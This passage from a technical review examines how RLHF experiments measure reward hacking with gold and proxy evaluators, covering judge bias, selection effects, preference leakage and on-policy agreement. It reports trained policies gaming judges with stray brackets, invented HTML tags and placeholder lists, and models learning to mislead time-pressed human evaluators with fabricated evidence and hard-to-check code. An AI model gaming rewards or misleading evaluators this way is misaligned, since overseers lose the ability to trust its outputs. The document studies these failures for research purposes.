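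The cost is that agreement now measures how well the proxy imitates one particular model. Suppose a proxy agrees with a gold model on 75% of pairs, and the gold model agrees with people on 62%. If the two sets of disagreements are unrelated, the proxy will agree with people on 56% of pairs:

0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.38 = 0.56

If they are related, the figure could be anywhere from 37% to 87%. The 75% that the experiment reports says little about which.

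The gold model's biases also count as correct. If it favours long responses, padding will count as an improvement, and a mitigation that stops the padding will look harmful. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* acknowledges this limit, describing its gold evaluator as a learned anchor, "not an independently established measure of human writing quality".

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the design on the grounds that real reward models imperfectly copy a much more complicated human judge, and training a small model to copy a large one simulates this. This is a good reason to expect the same general pattern, in which the gold score rises and then falls, but a weaker reason to expect the same numbers. Gao and colleagues' gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and a proxy may be able to imitate a model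 from its own family more easily than it can imitate people.

### Can a biased judge still reveal reward hacking?

*Rubric Dropout* argues that a gold judge can be useful even if it is biased. The paper accepts that its gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, can be wrong, so it relies on the direction of the gold and proxy score curves and puts no weight on the size of the gap between them. A judge that is always 10 points too harsh lowers its whole curve by 10 points, but that constant bias cannot make the curve fall while the proxy's rises.

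The argument also covers a more realistic kind of bias. Judges in this experiment pass or fail each criterion in a rubric. Let Q be the share of criteria that the responses truly meet, f the share of unmet criteria that a judge wrongly passes, and m the share of met criteria that it wrongly fails. The judge's score is then:

score = Q(1 − m) + (1 − Q)f = f + (1 − m − f)Q

With f at 0.2 and m at 0.1, a fall in true quality from 50% to 40% appears as a fall from 55% to 48%. Both measured figures are too high and the fall is too small, but its direction is right. The direction is right for any constant error rates that add up to less than 1.

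The same formula also applies to the training judge. If both judges had constant error rates, both curves would follow Q and move in the same direction. When the curves diverge, at least one judge's error rates must have changed as the policy changed. Reward hacking is one such change, since the policy finds responses that the training judge wrongly passes. But a change in the gold judge's error rates could also make the curves diverge.

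A gold judge's bias can vary with the policy's style even if the judge itself does not change. Suppose the judge always takes 10 points off responses built from a template of headings and lists, whatever their content. If the share of such responses grows from 10% to 90% during training, the average gold score falls by 8 points even if quality stays the same.

The authors concede that their test cannot rule this out, and the policy's style did change. Late in training, responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on science questions every response reached the length limit. The authors take this as evidence of hacking, and placeholder lists probably are worse answers. However, a style-dependent bias would also matter most when style changes this much.

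There are still two good reasons to accept the main finding for science. Training rewards outputs that exploit the training judge's weaknesses and doesn't use the gold judge, so the training judge's errors should change more. The gold score on science also fell from 67.5% to about 46%, so if quality had held steady, the gold judge would have had to start wrongly rejecting about a third of what it had accepted. The medical result is less secure because over steps 400 to 600 the gold score averaged only 3 points below its peak, and a modest change in the gold judge's errors could account for that.

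The same doubt applies to rubric dropout, the mitigation that gives the paper its name. Rubric dropout removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", is not rewarded every time. With about half the criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter policy's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Peak scores rose by about 2 points on science and hardly changed on medicine, so the main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak.

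Dropout also made the responses more varied, which a judge that penalises templates would reward regardless of content. The breakdown by criterion suggests this isn't the whole explanation. On science, the pass rate rose by 14 points for criteria requiring comparisons but by only 4 for criteria requiring examples, and a general penalty on templates would probably have affected both more evenly. Chance is a bigger concern for medicine. Most settings had only one run, and where the authors repeated a dropout run with a smaller model, the two averages differed by 3.1 points, more than the 1.9-point gain on medicine.

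Two further tests would help. Since the experiments included no human data, people could judge a sample of the criteria on which the two judges disagreed. Experimenters could also add a known bias to the gold judge and see how far the curve moves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already injects known biases into training judges to study how those biases set off reward hacking.

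### How much do the judge's instructions matter?

Yao and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images and should refuse only risky questions. Their simplest hand-written reward favoured refusals, giving 2 points for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering it. They chose Qwen3-VL-235B as their "oracle judge" because they had hundreds of checkpoints and thousands of samples to evaluate.

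The judge received the image, the question, a risk label and a reference answer. In one test it classified responses as reward hacking or not, using a description of hacking that included needless refusals and short templates. In another it scored responses from before and after reinforcement learning from 0 to 10. Under the simplest reward, it classified 42.6% of the smallest policy's responses as hacking, and that policy's responses scored an average of 0.98 points lower than those from before reinforcement learning. The largest policy's hacking rate was 18.3%, but its responses scored lower than before on 54.9% of prompts.

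The general conclusion is believable, because the reward explicitly favoured refusals and a needless refusal is easy to recognise. The exact rates are less trustworthy. The judge's prompt labelled which response came from the baseline and which from the trained model, and always presented them in that order. The policy, the judge and the model that wrote the reference answers all came from the Qwen family, so they may miss the same errors. In a separate test on charts, the judge also supplied part of the training reward.

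The researchers also wanted to show that training had created the failures. Among prompts where the training reward scored the new response above the old one, the hacking rate was often higher than the overall rate. This shows that the reward favoured bad responses, but the measure does not account for whether the old response to the same prompt was also bad.

The instructions given to a gold evaluator can even reverse which of two models it rates higher. Each judge on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders typically agree with one another. The judges preferred the trained model when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original when they assessed overall quality without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

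### Can training mislead people too?

Using human judges instead of a model would not remove bias that changes with the policy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured such a change using tasks with known answers. Unlike most experiments, theirs could therefore separate whether a response is correct, whether people think it is, and how the training reward scores it.

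In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people had established the correct answers without a time limit. The 35 evaluators had the passage but only three minutes, far too little time to read all of its roughly 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

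The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. The programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the answers came from before or after training.

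| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and it fell by 1.8 points in the general-reward case, according to figures cited in *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025). The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Evaluators did not try less hard after training either. They used the full three minutes on reading and spent slightly longer on programs. In one case their error rate was above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

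The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that often passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's attempt passed 58.3%, though it failed the evaluator's first test.

The programming task also shows that choosing a reward by its agreement with people can lead an experimenter to pick a flawed reward over a correct one. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person and another, while true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49.

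Xu's mathematical analysis suggests why a small bias in an evaluator can have a large effect. When two kinds of response earn almost the same reward, a tiny shift in reward can change which one is optimal. If honest answers earn 1.00 and persuasive wrong ones earn 0.99, an evaluator that gives the wrong ones an extra 0.02 for sounding confident makes them optimal. Xu proves that adding a bonus for varied output makes such switches gradual.

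If the gold evaluator has the same weaknesses as the proxy, both scores can rise while quality stays flat or falls. A rise in both is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, and an experiment with human evaluators can miss reward hacking altogether.

### How well has the evidence held up?

A 2026 critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the passage, so they could only favour arguments that sounded right, and the policy could not learn to answer correctly.

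The critics reran the general-reward experiment with a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but reintroduced the missing-information problems, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, as it had in the original. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the shortened passages. In the programming experiment, the software also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

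Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that shortening inputs is common in popular training software. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate supervisors who lack the time to check long documents. That situation is realistic, but their original paper presented the setup as standard RLHF without describing this choice. The paper is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

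The critics did not repeat the human measurements, and the human evaluators did have access to the full passages. People accepted many more of the policy's wrong answers after it changed, whatever caused the change. This shows that a human evaluator's error rate can shift substantially with the policy's style, at least under time pressure.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but does not establish how common the problem is. Even the critics accept that optimising for users' approval has produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators, while misleading language became more common. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" increased by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Ratings and misleading language rose together, but these results do not show that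 the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

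## Why must the gold evaluator be kept out of training?

Every gold evaluator, human or model, makes mistakes. Mistakes unrelated to how the experimenter produced the responses tend to average out over many prompts. They stop averaging out when the experimenter trains a policy to raise the evaluator's score, or uses that score to choose between policies, because both favour responses that the evaluator overrates. The score is then no longer an independent measure of quality.

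Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality X and unrelated noise Z, and both follow normal distributions. The average true quality of items with score s is then:

expected quality = average quality + (s − average score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of a high scorer's apparent advantage is real and the rest is noise. Gao and colleagues apply this calculation to proxy rewards, but it also applies to a gold score once someone selects by it. Real evaluators can be worse, because their errors often follow a pattern, such as favoring long answers, that a policy can learn to exploit.

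The gold evaluator's errors can enter an experiment in four ways. The experimenter can use its scores as the policy's reward, train the proxy on its judgments of the test pairs, or use its scores to choose which settings or checkpoint to report. The evaluator can also share a model family or training data with the proxy or the policy.

### When the evaluator supplies the reward

If the same evaluator supplies both the reward and the final score, the proxy and gold curves are identical, so there is no gap between them to reveal overoptimisation.

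In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that shows what researchers would miss if the gold evaluator were also used in training. They trained small policies on school maths problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with access to the correct solution to judge each answer. Without a KL penalty or any other restraint, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool the judge by adding stray brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's score rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained the same way fell from 37.5% accuracy to 1.9%.

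The researchers could see this because a simple program can check the answer to a maths problem. An experiment on summaries needs a second evaluator that the policy has not trained against, because no program can check whether a summary is good.

### When the evaluator's verdicts train the proxy

A reward model can memorise the pairs it trains on, so agreement on those pairs partly measures memorisation. Suppose a fifth of the test pairs are also in the training data, and the proxy agrees with the gold evaluator on 95% of those and 70% of the rest. The experimenter would report 75% agreement, although agreement on new pairs is only 70%.

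Splitting the data by pair can leak verdicts even when no pair appears twice. If a labeller ranked responses A, B and C in that order, and the training set contains A over B and B over C, the verdict on A and C follows from those two pairs. Splitting by prompt avoids this because it keeps all comparisons for a prompt in the same set.

In synthetic experiments, however, the gold model labels the proxy's training pairs by design. This is consistent with the rule, which applies to individual judgements rather than to the gold model as a whole. The gold model stands in for the people who, in ordinary RLHF, both supply the training labels and decide whether the finished policy is any good. The experiment measures how well a proxy generalises from a limited sample of gold labels, so the proxy has to be trained on some of them. Its training must exclude the gold labels for the test pairs, and those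 pairs should come from prompts that are absent from its training data. The gold model's scores for the policy's responses must also not be used in the reward or in any decision about the run.

Even with a clean split, the gold model's biases count as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup cannot capture the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### When the evaluator chooses the settings

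Experimenters usually try several values for training settings, such as the strength of the KL penalty, and report the best result. They often report results as a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's response to a reference response.

Suppose an experimenter tries 20 settings that all produce equally good policies, each with a true win rate of 50%, and scores each one on 500 prompts. The standard error of each score is:

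√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring setting will therefore have a win rate of about 54.2%, although it is no better than the others. On 500 new prompts, the same policy would have an expected win rate of 50%.

The excess is 1.9 points with three settings and 2.8 with six. A researcher who tries 20 settings of a new method and three of the baseline inflates the new method's score by over two points more than the baseline's. Using 2,000 prompts instead of 500 would halve the excess in each case.

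The example assumes that the scores' errors are independent. If every setting is tested on the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises all the scores together, and only errors that differ between settings can lead to the wrong choice. Real differences between settings also make more of the winner's lead real. By Gao and colleagues' formula, if the true win rates had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring of 20 settings would appear about 7 points better than average, and 4.5 of those points would be real. If the standard deviation were 10 points, about 95% of the apparent lead would be real.

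Using the gold score to choose when to stop training is another kind of selection. Luck can inflate the result, but the bigger problem is that the gold score shows when quality peaked, which the proxy reward cannot show because it keeps rising during overoptimisation. Ono and colleagues measured the gold score every 50 steps and reported both the final win rate and the best one during training. On a summarisation task, standard training peaked at 55.8% but finished at 21.0%. Their method, SignCert-PO, peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. Stopping each run at its best checkpoint would shrink the gap between the methods from 39 points to about 6.

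Chance cannot explain most of a 35-point recovery, so the better policy really existed. But the experimenter found it by consulting the gold evaluator 40 times during the run, and a developer who relies on human judges could rarely afford to check that often. The final scores estimate what a developer would get by training for a fixed time without checking, while the best scores estimate what frequent, reliable checks would achieve. Many developers will fall somewhere in between.

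### How much could selection have biased two recent papers?

SignCert-PO gives less weight to a response when a small change in the reward model would reverse whether training encourages or discourages it. Ono and colleagues state that they chose every method's settings by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. They tried six KL penalties for standard training, six thresholds for SignCert-PO, and two earlier mitigations, AdvPO with four settings and BSPO with three. They also report the best threshold's win rate as their headline result, without testing that threshold separately.

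With 512 evaluation prompts, the best of six equally good settings would score about 2.8 points too high in a single run, or about 1.6 points too high when averaged over three independent runs. The other methods benefited from selection too, so selection would give SignCert-PO a net advantage of only about half a point over AdvPO. Its lead over AdvPO with the smallest model was 13 points. SignCert-PO's thresholds also gave very different results, from 20.3% to 60.0%, with the second best at 53.4%, so luck had little influence on which threshold scored best.

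The smaller gaps are less reliable. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, SignCert-PO had a win rate of 91.2% on summaries, compared with 89.9% for standard training. For models of that size, the researchers tuned SignCert-PO's threshold but not the baseline's KL penalty. Choosing the best-scoring threshold could by itself add about a point to a three-run average at that win rate, which is most of the 1.3-point difference.

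Using the gold evaluator to find the threshold in the first place helped more. The best value was 0.4 for the smallest model, Pythia 1B, and 0.1 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A developer who reused 0.1 for Pythia would have ended up with a model that scored 20.3%, no better than standard training. Still, differences that large are easy to detect, and about 100 human comparisons per threshold would have ruled out the worst choices.

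Ono and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on one judge by scoring the same checkpoints of the Pythia 1B summarisation policies with two other models. One, Gemma-3-27B, belongs to a different family from the gold models, the proxies and the policies. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs where available. UWO is a mitigation that uses several reward models at once.

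| Method | Skywork (gold model) | GPT-4.1 Nano | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 28.6 | 13.3 ± 3.5 |
| UWO | 6.1 ± 3.6 | – | 3.5 ± 2.0 |
| BSPO | 40.4 ± 1.2 | – | 21.9 ± 1.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 ± 2.6 | – | 25.1 ± 3.8 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 78.5 | 43.7 ± 1.2 |

All five methods keep their order under Gemma, and SignCert-PO's lead over AdvPO grows from 13 points to 19. This is good evidence that the ranking does not come from a quirk of Skywork. The absolute figures are much less stable. Skywork and GPT-4.1 Nano rate SignCert-PO's summaries above the human-written references more often than not, but Gemma does not. The check covers only the setting with the widest gaps, and it reuses policies that Skywork's scores had helped to choose. It does not show whether another judge would reproduce the leads of one or two points in other settings.

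Ackermann and colleagues tested gradient regularisation, which steers training away from solutions where small changes to the policy would change the reward sharply. In their experiments on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the proxy's training pairs and judged the final win rates. They stopped each run early based on its win rate on the training prompts, so chance results on the test prompts could not affect the stopping point. But if GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the win rates on the training prompts, the stopping point still depended on the gold evaluator.

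With the largest policy, gradient regularisation won 59.2% of comparisons and the KL penalty won 52.8%. With the two smaller policies, gradient regularisation led the next best method by 1.6 and 1.1 points. Choosing the best of several settings probably did not create these leads, because the KL penalty had more chances to score well by luck. The paper lists five KL strengths against three for gradient regularisation at the smaller sizes, and two against one at the largest. With 500 test prompts, this difference in the number of settings would favour the KL penalty by about 0.6 points at the middle size. The count is uncertain, because the list omits the regularisation strength that the paper later reports as best.

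Sampling error is a bigger worry for the small leads, since each win rate would have a standard error of about 2 points. The researchers repeated the procedure three times at the middle size, and gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by between 1.6 and 3.2 points. This makes it more likely that the advantage is real, at least with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge.

The main performance gaps reported in the two papers are not comparable. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every AlpacaFarm run early, which protects weak methods from collapsing late in training. In the other paper, that late collapse accounts for most of SignCert-PO's 39-point lead over standard training.

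### When the evaluator resembles the proxy or the policy

Even an evaluator kept out of training can lose its independence if it makes the same mistakes as the proxy. Suppose the proxy prefers the wrong response on 25% of pairs and the gold evaluator on 20%. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 65% of pairs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong together on 12% of pairs instead of 5%, and agreement rises to 79% even though neither model is more accurate.

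In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect between a judge and a policy. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each wrote responses to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a "student" model on each set. The three large models then judged the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gave its own student 60% and the other judge gave that student 40%, the average would be 50% and the score would be 20%.

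For GPT-4o and Gemini, with a 7-billion-parameter student, the score was 23.6%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the effect varies a good deal between models. The researchers then changed how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
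| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The most relevant result for RLHF is that leakage was only 5.2% when the large models chose between pairs of responses instead of writing them. Gold models in synthetic experiments also choose between pairs. However, the student models in this test learned directly from the preference labels, and a policy that trains for longer against a reward model might pick up more of the judge's preferences.

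Asking a judge whether it recognises its student does not guard against leakage. The judges did no better than guessing, although a small classifier trained for the task identified which student had written a response 82.4% of the time. Much of the leakage comes from style. In a later test, rewriting the responses in a neutral style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

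The leakage score compares judges with each other, so part of it could reflect legitimate differences in taste. Li and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-4's judgments with human verdicts on pairs where one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when people preferred the other response than when they preferred the one from that model. Changing GPT-4's instructions did not help, but correcting its scores with a separate held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

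Choosing a judge from another company reduces this favouritism but does not make its errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A model acting as judge overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

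Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in panels of judges choosing between two responses. If n judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, the panel gives about as much independent information as this number of judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main panel had ten judges: five small open models, each prompted in two ways. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07.

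Some of the errors the three leading models share may be mistakes in the reference labels. These models agreed with the labels 92% of the time. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each model erred independently on 5% of pairs, the models would still match the labels about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Label mistakes could explain a good part of the 0.56 correlation, though probably not all of it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between two different kinds of judge, but could not separate shared training from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters.

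In Ono and colleagues' check, Gemma's support is therefore weaker evidence than support from a fully independent evaluator would be. It is still some evidence, and a human check on a sample of the same summaries would add more than a third language model.

### A workable division of prompts and judges

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by giving each set of prompts one job:

| Stage | Prompts | Judge | What the verdicts decide |
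|---|---|---|---|
| Train the proxy | Training | Gold evaluator or labellers | What the proxy learns |
| Train the policy | Training | Proxy | What the policy learns |
| Tune | Validation | Gold evaluator | Settings and stopping point |
| Test | Test | Gold evaluator | Nothing |
| Cross-check | Random sample of test prompts | People, and a model from another family | Nothing |

The same division works for measuring the proxy. The experimenter can compare reward models on validation pairs, then report the chosen model's pairwise agreement on test pairs.

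Using a separate test set often takes little extra work. The summarisation dataset that Ono and colleagues used has about 6,000 evaluation prompts, and they computed their win rates on 512. They could have tuned on those 512 and scored the chosen policies on 2,000 others, which would also have halved the standard error. If a researcher revises a method after seeing its test results, those prompts become validation prompts, and the next version needs new test prompts.

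Every method should get the same number of settings and the same number of gold verdicts for tuning, and the paper should report both numbers. The fairest stopping rule is one that a developer could also follow, such as a fixed number of steps, a limit on KL divergence or a small budget of human comparisons. The best score during training is still worth reporting alongside the result, as an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve.

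For the human check, people can compare two methods' responses to the same prompts without knowing which method produced which. With 300 prompts, the 95% interval is at most about ±5.7 points. That is enough to confirm a clear preference, but confirming a lead of one or two points would take thousands of comparisons.

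## Does agreement hold up as the policy changes?

Experimenters usually measure pairwise agreement before they train the policy, on pairs of responses that the starting policy wrote. Those pairs resemble the reward model's training data, but the policy's later responses may not. A reward model that ranks 75% of the early pairs correctly may do much worse on pairs of later responses.

On-policy agreement is pairwise agreement on responses from the policy at a given point in training. Tracking it shows whether the reward model still ranks responses correctly while the policy is learning from it.

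### Measuring agreement at successive checkpoints

The experimenter fixes a set of held-out prompts and saves a checkpoint of the policy at regular intervals. Each checkpoint generates two new responses to every prompt, and the experimenter calculates agreement on these pairs. Ono and colleagues did this every 50 training steps.

Using the same prompts each time ensures that a change in agreement comes from the policy. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, should match the one in training, because at a temperature near zero the two responses would be almost identical. Plotting agreement against KL divergence as well as training steps also helps, since one method may move the policy much faster than another.

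With 500 prompts, each measurement has a 95% interval of about ±4 points, narrow enough to detect a fall from 70% to 60%. Testing forty checkpoints would require 20,000 verdicts. A gold model can easily supply these, but collecting them from people is expensive. A team that relies on human judges could limit testing to the start, middle and end of a run, which would require 1,500 verdicts.

### How far does agreement fall?

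In Ono and colleagues' summarisation runs with Pythia 1B, on-policy agreement under standard training fell towards 50% as KL divergence grew, so the proxy ended up ranking the policy's responses little better than chance. Under SignCert-PO, their mitigation, agreement stayed around 60%. It was also higher at every level of KL divergence, so the difference was not only due to the policy moving less.

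They also averaged agreement over each run, trying six strengths of SignCert-PO:

| Policy and proxy | Standard training | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 52.9% | 60.3% to 64.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 65.8% | 67.1% to 71.7% |

The preference labels came from a gold model, so label noise cannot explain the low agreement. Over the whole Pythia run, the proxy's agreement with the gold model was only about 6% of the way from chance to perfect. The Qwen proxy did much better under the same standard method, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the models.

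Average agreement under standard training rose somewhat, to 59.8% for Pythia and 69.5% for Qwen, when the researchers increased the number of preference pairs from 116,000 to 2.3 million. Part of this gain may come from a proxy that was better to begin with, and the researchers also retuned the KL penalty for each amount of data. The paper claims that SignCert-PO kept agreement higher in every setting, but three of its 48 comparisons are exceptions, all at the two mildest strengths. These exceptions are small and come from single runs.

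The paper also reports that a 1-billion-parameter proxy lost accuracy faster than a 2.8-billion-parameter one that started at a similar level. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proxy size, because the larger proxy was also used with a larger policy, a different gold model and a different KL penalty.

### From wrong rankings to wrong updates

In these experiments, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt. The training algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score, rather than by comparing responses in pairs. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an advantage with the wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

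Ono and colleagues measured how often the proxy and gold models disagreed on the sign of a response's advantage. This error rate grew during standard training but stayed substantially lower throughout training with SignCert-PO.

Errors in advantage signs and errors in pairwise ranking usually occur together, but a proxy can make one without the other. Suppose the gold model gives four responses scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the proxy gives them 1, 2, 3 and 10. The proxy ranks every pair correctly, but its exaggerated score for the fourth response raises the average from 2.5 to 4. The third response therefore has a negative advantage under the proxy and a positive one under the gold model, so its update is reversed. An experimenter who already has gold scores for whole groups can calculate both measures without collecting more gold scores.

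### Proxies that agree at the start and diverge later

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that a held-out test often cannot identify the proxies that will stay accurate, which makes falling agreement harder to prevent. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed between copies of the same size. The seed set each copy's initial parameters and its sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

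The 25 models scored nearly the same on held-out pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% agreement with human preferences, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more in best-of-n selection, where two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses out of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue.

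Some of those choices may have been near ties, so the scores are more informative than the choices themselves. Any reward model will tend to overrate the responses it selects, so the researchers checked how other reward models scored the same responses. Models from the same pretraining run gave them much higher scores than models from different runs did, and the difference remained with larger models. Models with shared pretraining evidently made some of the same errors.

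During RLHF, the team also sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most sharply when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between reward models that had different pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification: the preference data determine how a reward model should rank familiar responses but not how it should score unfamiliar ones. Their measurements compare proxies with one another, so they give only an upper limit on accuracy. When two proxies disagree about a pair, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 40% of pairs, their average agreement with any gold evaluator can be at most 80%. Proxies that agree can still be wrong, because they may share an error, which is also why averaging several reward models does not remove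 reward hacking. Still, the comparison needs no gold verdicts, so a developer could run it at every checkpoint as an early warning.

Later experiments with gold models, including the SignCert-PO runs, measured the proxy's accuracy directly and found the decline that growing disagreement had suggested.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a second reason why good held-out agreement may not last. A reward model is usually too simple to match human judgement everywhere, so training makes it accurate where the data are. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve may fit that stretch well but miss badly further along, and more points from the same stretch will not help. The paper proves that even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses, the reward model that fits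 them best is generally not the one that fits the current policy's responses best.

In a small worked example, there is one prompt, and each response is a point in a square. The true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units. The reward model accurately ranks pairs of responses from the starting policy, but as the policy changes, agreement drops quickly, and the true reward rises and then falls.

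The researchers avoid the cost of new comparisons by retraining the reward model on the old ones, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For responses a and b, the weight is:

weight = [p_now(a) × p_now(b)] / [p_start(a) × p_start(b)]

Here p_now and p_start are the probabilities that the current and starting policies write the response. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write a and twice as likely to write b, the pair gets a weight of six. In the worked system, retraining after every 200,000 samples restored the proxy's accuracy near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward within three rounds.

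In language tasks, the weights become unmanageable. If each of two responses has 50 tokens, and the current policy is 1.2 times as likely to write each token, the pair's weight is about 83 million. A few such pairs would outweigh the rest of the data. The researchers therefore capped the ratio at 10 and raised the result to the power 0.001. After that, a pair can gain at most about 0.2% in weight, and one that has become 83 million times less likely loses only about 2%. This made the weights in the language experiments much more even than the theory prescribes.

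The method still raised the win rate on summaries with Pythia 1B, from 62.9% under standard training to 73.6%. However, each time it retrained the reward model, it also moved the reference point of the KL penalty from the starting policy to the current one. In single runs of each variant, standard training reached 59.6%, moving the reference point alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference point alone therefore produced about two thirds of the gain.

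It is unclear how much the weights contributed to the rest. The comparison did not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, and raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 produced win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no consistent trend. Agreement was measured only in the worked system, so the evidence that reweighting restores on-policy agreement for language models is indirect.

### Can the proxy become more accurate during training?

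Ackermann and colleagues offer an explanation for why moving the reference point helps so much. They sampled responses from the current policy, labelled pairs of them with the gold model and calculated the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss, which reward model training minimises. They moved the reference point at intervals without changing the reward model. After each move, the policy's reward rose quickly and then levelled off. The loss fell once the reward had stabilised, so the next stage began with a proxy that predicted the gold model's labels better.

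Gradient regularisation, their main method, had a stronger effect. In runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the researchers measured the loss on 4,096 pairs. With strong regularisation, the loss fell below its initial value. They did not see this with a KL penalty or a moving reference point. A proxy can therefore predict preferences better on the current policy's responses than on responses like those it was trained on. Agreement often declines as the policy changes, but training can steer the policy towards responses on which the proxy is accurate.

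Unlike agreement, loss also depends on the size of the score differences. Suppose a proxy ranks 70% of pairs correctly and always separates the two scores by 3. Its loss is 0.95, mostly because the pairs it ranks wrongly are also separated by 3. A proxy that gives every response the same score has a loss of only 0.69, although it cannot rank anything. A falling loss may therefore mean that the proxy ranks responses better, or only that its score differences have shrunk. Reporting agreement on the same 4,096 pairs would distinguish the two.

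### Unfamiliar responses or closer calls?

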